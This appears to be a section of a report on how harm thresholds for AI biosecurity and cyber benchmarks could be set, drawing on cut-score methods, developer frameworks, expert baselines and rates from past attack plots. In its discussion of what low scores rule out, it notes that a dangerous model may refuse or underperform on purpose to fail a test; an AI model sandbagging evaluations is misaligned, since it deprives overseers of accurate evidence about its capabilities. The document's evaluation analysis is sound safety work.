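The percentage of people at the passing score who should be qualified depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other. If passing an unqualified person is as bad as failing a qualified one, it is 50%. If passing an unqualified person is twice as bad, it is 67%, so that there are two qualified people at that score for every unqualified one.

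When both groups' scores follow normal curves with the same standard deviation s, a formula gives the cut:

cut = (M₁ + M₂) / 2 + s² / (M₁ − M₂) × ln(F / D)

M₁ is the high group's mean and M₂ is the low group's. F is the weight on false alarms, which place a member of the low group in the high group. It equals the low group's share of all test-takers multiplied by the loss assigned to a false alarm. D is the weight on misses, which place a member of the high group in the low group. It equals the high group's share multiplied by the loss assigned to a miss. At the cut, the low group's curve multiplied by F has the same height as the high group's curve multiplied by D.

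For VCT, the means are 22 and 5. With an invented standard deviation of 8, the midpoint is 13.5 and s² / (M₁ − M₂) is 64 / 17, or about 3.8.

| Weight on false alarms : misses | Cut | Novices above the cut | Virologists below the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 : 1 | 22.2% | 2% | 51% |
| 1 : 1 | 13.5% | 14% | 14% |
| 1 : 10 | 4.8% | 51% | 2% |

Changing the weights moves the cut across the whole gap between the group averages, although the scores stay the same. The weights have to come from outside the test. (Real scores would fit the curves badly, since these put about a quarter of the novices below zero.)

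When the groups' scores overlap less, the cutoff depends less on the weights. With a standard deviation of 4, the same weights would move it only to 15.7% or 11.3%. The test would then be better at distinguishing virologists from novices, but it would provide no more information about the score at which danger begins.

### Why the method does not carry over

The contrasting-groups method works when judges sort people by the ability that the pass mark is supposed to certify. To set a pass mark for X-ray technologists, judges can watch them work and inspect their images. For a harm threshold, judges would have to sort people by whether they could cause a mass-casualty attack. Sorting them into virologists and novices does not do this, because a virologist may never have built a virus from its genetic sequence, and a novice may have money, patience and skilled friends.

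If a test is meant to predict later success, Zieky and Perie say the judges should wait for the outcome, such as the end of a training course. For an AI hazard benchmark, the outcome would be an attack. Success at harmless laboratory work is the nearest substitute, but few people have achieved it under test conditions. Zieky and Perie suggest having at least 100 people at each level, but only nine completed the core tasks in the Active Site trial.

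The cut also moves when the groups change. Shepard points out that Berk's cut depends on how little the uninstructed students know and on how long and how well the others were taught. If SecureBio compared virologists with biology graduates who averaged 12%, the midpoint would rise from 13.5% to 17% without any model becoming safer.

In New Jersey, Koffler used the method on an eleventh-grade mathematics test, and the two groups' scores overlapped so much that every student passed at the resulting cut score. One possible reason is that the weakest students had already dropped out of school, leaving mostly borderline students in the "unqualified" group.

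Even a harm threshold that was valid for people would not necessarily apply to AI models. A virologist who scores 22% also has practical training, a laboratory and colleagues to ask. A model with the same score has none of these, but it can advise thousands of people at once.

Zieky and Perie also want judges to have no personal reason to be strict or lenient. A developer that decides whether its own model is too dangerous to release has an obvious reason to be lenient.

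Even if researchers overcame all this and measured exactly how harm rises with score, they still would not have a threshold. Block proposed a similar approach for education: measure how later learning depends on a test score, then pick the cut score that gives the best results. As Shepard recounts, Glass objected that if more skill always helps, the best cut is 100%. Hazard benchmarks have the reverse problem. If more ability always adds danger, the safest cut is zero, and no developer could release anything. Someone has to decide how much extra risk is worth accepting for a model's benefits before researchers can use the measured relationship to set a threshold.

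### Cut scores from expert judgement

Testers can also set a cut score without comparing groups. In Angoff's method, each judge imagines a barely qualified person and estimates that person's chance of answering each question correctly. The sum of these chances is the cut score. Biosecurity specialists could make the same estimates for a model barely able to help an attacker.

Nobody has observed such a model, so the specialists would have little to base their estimates on. Judgements vary even when the test-takers are familiar. Shepard cites a surgery exam that 23% of candidates would have failed under one method of this kind and 46% under another. Zieky and Perie conclude that there is no true cut score for judges to discover, and that different judges will set different cut scores.

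People usually defend a flawed standard as better than none. Shepard thinks this holds only if someone will make the decision with or without the test, and if the standard does more good than its mistakes do harm. Decisions to release a model meet the first condition, because a company has to either release it or hold it back. The defence is reasonable for a cut-off that its makers present as a judgement, but it doesn't support the claim that the gap between virologists' and novices' scores shows where the cut-off should be.

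### How developers define their thresholds

Developers mostly describe thresholds by the help a model could give. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, as Wallace and colleagues summarise it, a model reaches the High level in biology if it gives novices enough help, beyond what they could get without it, to create known biological threats.

Gupta and colleagues compared this wording with that of other developers. Amazon refers to people who are not experts in the subject, Anthropic to people with an undergraduate background, and Google DeepMind to "medium resourced" actors. Meta measures uplift against textbooks, the internet and existing AI. Because this baseline includes existing AI, a model's measured uplift shrinks whenever a competitor releases something similar. Only Amazon explicitly requires that the help be reliable enough to produce and deploy a weapon, and its researchers still had to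 choose the numbers for their study.

A laboratory trial could test such definitions fairly directly, but a benchmark can't. VCT involves no novices, and no particular score on it corresponds to "meaningful" help.

In cybersecurity, the definition is closer to something testers can observe. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, names Astra as the first model to reach the Critical level. This means that, with suitable tools and access, Astra can find previously unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended systems without human direction at every stage. Testers can give a model a copy of real software and watch whether it breaks in, rather than infer the ability from a quiz, though they still have to judge how many systems count as "many".

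Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had described the evidence about Astra as preliminary. OpenAI then gathered more evidence and ran further tests before deciding. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting its framework, so its definitions may have changed since. Constantin also puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. The weight on false alarms should include overhead like this, since it would bring no benefit if the model were harmless.

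### Expert baselines as warning lines

Developers use scores as warning signs, often by comparing a model with human experts. OpenAI defines the expert level differently from test to test. On TroubleshootingBench and ProtocolQA, it is the 80th percentile of individual experts' scores. On the tacit knowledge test, it is the score obtained by taking the experts' most common answer to each question, which is usually higher than the score of one expert working alone.

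The TroubleshootingBench cutoff is the 80th percentile of scores from twelve people with PhDs, who answered one question on each of 52 protocols. By the usual calculation, that percentile falls between the third and fourth highest scores, so the cutoff depends mainly on two people. Recruiting more experts would make it more stable but would not bring it closer to the level at which a model becomes dangerous.

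OpenAI has not treated expert performance as the threshold. On VCT, o3 outscored 94% of virologists, and OpenAI still rated the model below High. That may have been correct, because the test covers only part of what an attacker needs. But without other evidence, a company can't cite a score below the expert baseline as proof of safety and then dismiss a score above it.

In Amazon's study of attack plans, all four fields met the criterion of expert-level instruction, but only one showed material uplift. If Amazon had used that criterion as the threshold, the other three fields would have been false alarms. The criterion did work as a reason to look more closely, because it included the field with material uplift. But this is weak evidence for the criterion, because it is a single success and a criterion that every field meets could hardly have missed that field.

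An expert baseline doesn't help a developer decide which models to study more closely if every new model beats it. This is now a general problem with expert baselines. All 13 open-weight models in the Beam report beat the experts on HPCT. The developer would need a harder test, or enough money to study every model.

### Earlier models as reference points

A developer can avoid locating the threshold by comparing a new model with an older one that it has already judged safe. OpenAI did this in August 2025, before releasing gpt-oss. On OpenAI's own tests, a version of gpt-oss trained for misuse was weaker overall than o3, which OpenAI had rated below High. On four SecureBio tests, the two were about equal on average. Wallace and colleagues write that these results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

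The reasoning is attractive because it doesn't depend on where the harm threshold is. If o3 is below the threshold and gpt-oss is no more capable than o3, gpt-oss must be below it too.

But any mistake in the judgement about o3 carries over to the conclusion. Suppose there was a 10% chance that o3 had reached the High level. If gpt-oss is equally capable, the comparison can't justify more than 90% confidence that gpt-oss is below High, however many benchmarks OpenAI adds. Only better evidence about o3, or direct evidence about gpt-oss, could raise that figure.

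Models with equal scores may also pose different risks. OpenAI ran o3 on its own servers, where it could monitor users and withdraw the model, but it can't recall gpt-oss from people who have downloaded it. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that benchmark scores leave out other differences, such as how easy a model is to train further and how often it makes things up.

They also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models to see how much its release would add to what was already available. On most biology tests, an existing open model scored at or near the level of the original gpt-oss. They concluded that the release might add a little biological capability without substantially advancing the frontier.

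Comparing each new open model only with the best existing one can miss a large cumulative increase. If each model scores three points above the last, a difference within the margin of error, every release looks like a negligible change, but ten of them add 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could reach the High or Critical level this way, and recommend considering the total risk as well as the risk each release adds.

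Keeping the same reference model prevents the drift, but the reference soon goes out of date. GPT-5.5 outscored o3 on VCT, so OpenAI's judgement about o3 does not cover GPT-5.5, although the higher score does not show that GPT-5.5 is dangerous.

### Thresholds from past attacks

Gupta and colleagues came closest to linking their criteria to real harm. They used records of past plots to calculate how often the plotters used a weapon and how often an attack caused mass casualties. They compared these rates with experts' estimates of how likely the model-assisted plans were to succeed. Technical and operational experts gave separate estimates, and the researchers used the lower of the two groups' averages.

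| Field | Past cases | Delivery: past rate | Delivery: plans | Mass casualties: past rate | Mass casualties: plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 387 | 55% | 11% | 3% | 11% |
| Biological | 89 | 26% | 7% | 4% | 2.6% |
| Radiological | 42 | 7% | 23% | 2% | 21% |
| Nuclear | 23 | 17% | 8% | – | – |

The 23 nuclear cases are thefts or diversions of high-threat material. Authorities recovered the material in 19 of them, which leaves a possible success rate of 17%.

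These thresholds are lowest where past attackers did worst. The chemical plans failed the delivery test with an estimated 11% chance of success, which would have passed easily in the radiological field. Past attackers may have failed because the attack is difficult, in which case even modest odds are alarming, or because the few who tried were incompetent.

Three of the 42 radiological plots led to the use of a weapon, which is compatible with a true rate as high as about 19%. The rate estimated for the plans, 23%, is higher than that, so the small number of plots probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

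The biological result for mass casualties depends more on the choice of threshold. None of the 89 plots caused 100 or more casualties, so the researchers used the four that caused at least ten as an upper bound. If they had used the observed rate of zero as the threshold, the biological plans would have exceeded it. Biology would still not have met Amazon's overall standard, because the model did not produce material uplift in that area.

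The comparison with past plots includes only plans made with the model. People using a search engine might also have produced plans that passed, so the separate uplift requirement is essential. Still, the method includes an explicit threshold for how much success is too much, which a comparison of virologists with novices lacks.

### What a low score can rule out

The best argument for using benchmarks without a harm threshold is that a low score can be reassuring even when a high score is ambiguous. Li and colleagues make this argument for WMDP. A model that does badly probably lacks knowledge that an attacker would need, but one that does well may still be unable to combine its knowledge into the steps for making a weapon.

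Wallace and colleagues reason similarly about cybersecurity. They expected that a human professional could break into all five of their simulated networks, and every model failed on all five without hints. They treat such failure as a strong sign that a model lacks skills needed to carry out attacks on its own, but do not treat success as proof that it has reached the High level.

Some invented numbers show the asymmetry. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and that 95% of dangerous models and 60% of harmless ones pass a test. Failing the test then lowers a model's chance of being dangerous from 10% to 1.4%, while passing raises it to only 15%.

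The reassurance depends on dangerous models rarely failing. If only 70% of them would pass, the chance that a failing model is dangerous is almost 8%, barely below the original 10%. Nobody can measure this pass rate directly, since no one has a collection of models known to be dangerous. But there are several ways a dangerous model could fail:

- It may refuse to answer, as gpt-oss did on Gryphon Free Response, or underperform on purpose.
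- The test may cover the wrong route to an attack. Li and colleagues make this criticism of earlier hazard tests, which examined only a few specific routes.
- An attacker may try many times. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of professional-level hacking puzzles. Someone searching open-source code for flaws could afford that, but someone inside a live network would risk detection.

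A test used to rule out danger also needs a low cutoff. In the worked example for VCT, a cutoff at the virologists' average of 22% missed half of the virologists, so a score just below it would be little reassurance. To miss only 2% of them, the cutoff had to be near 5%, and GPT-5.5 scored about ten times that. VCT may still help to rule out danger from a small model or one trained without virology data, but it can no longer do so for the leading models.

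### What a high score settles

Passing a test usually does little to settle whether a model is dangerous, because critics can always point to a harder task that the model has not yet done. If a model answers obscure questions about viruses, they can reply that laboratory work requires troubleshooting. If it troubleshoots well, they can reply that a novice may not know what to ask it. If it helps novices with a few laboratory tasks, they can reply that those tasks are easier than making a weapon. Each reply is reasonable, but a developer that accepts them all will keep building harder tests and never have a result that requires it to act.

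If a model scores high, its developer can no longer cite a lack of hazardous knowledge as a reason to release it. A developer that relied on that argument then needs to show that its safeguards work, or that the remaining obstacles would stop an attacker even with the model's help. The developer can be required to show this without any claim that the model has crossed a harm threshold.

Developers and governments could also agree beforehand on a test hard enough that passing it would justify costly action. For example, non-experts could get a budget, a basic laboratory and three months to make a harmless virus from start to finish, half with a model's help and half with only the internet.

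Such a trial would measure the help that developers' definitions describe, but someone would still have to choose the success rate that would justify action. If 5% of the people with the model succeeded and nobody without it did, some would want to restrict the model immediately, while others would wait for a larger effect. If most people in both groups succeeded, the danger would be serious, but restricting the model would do little to reduce it.
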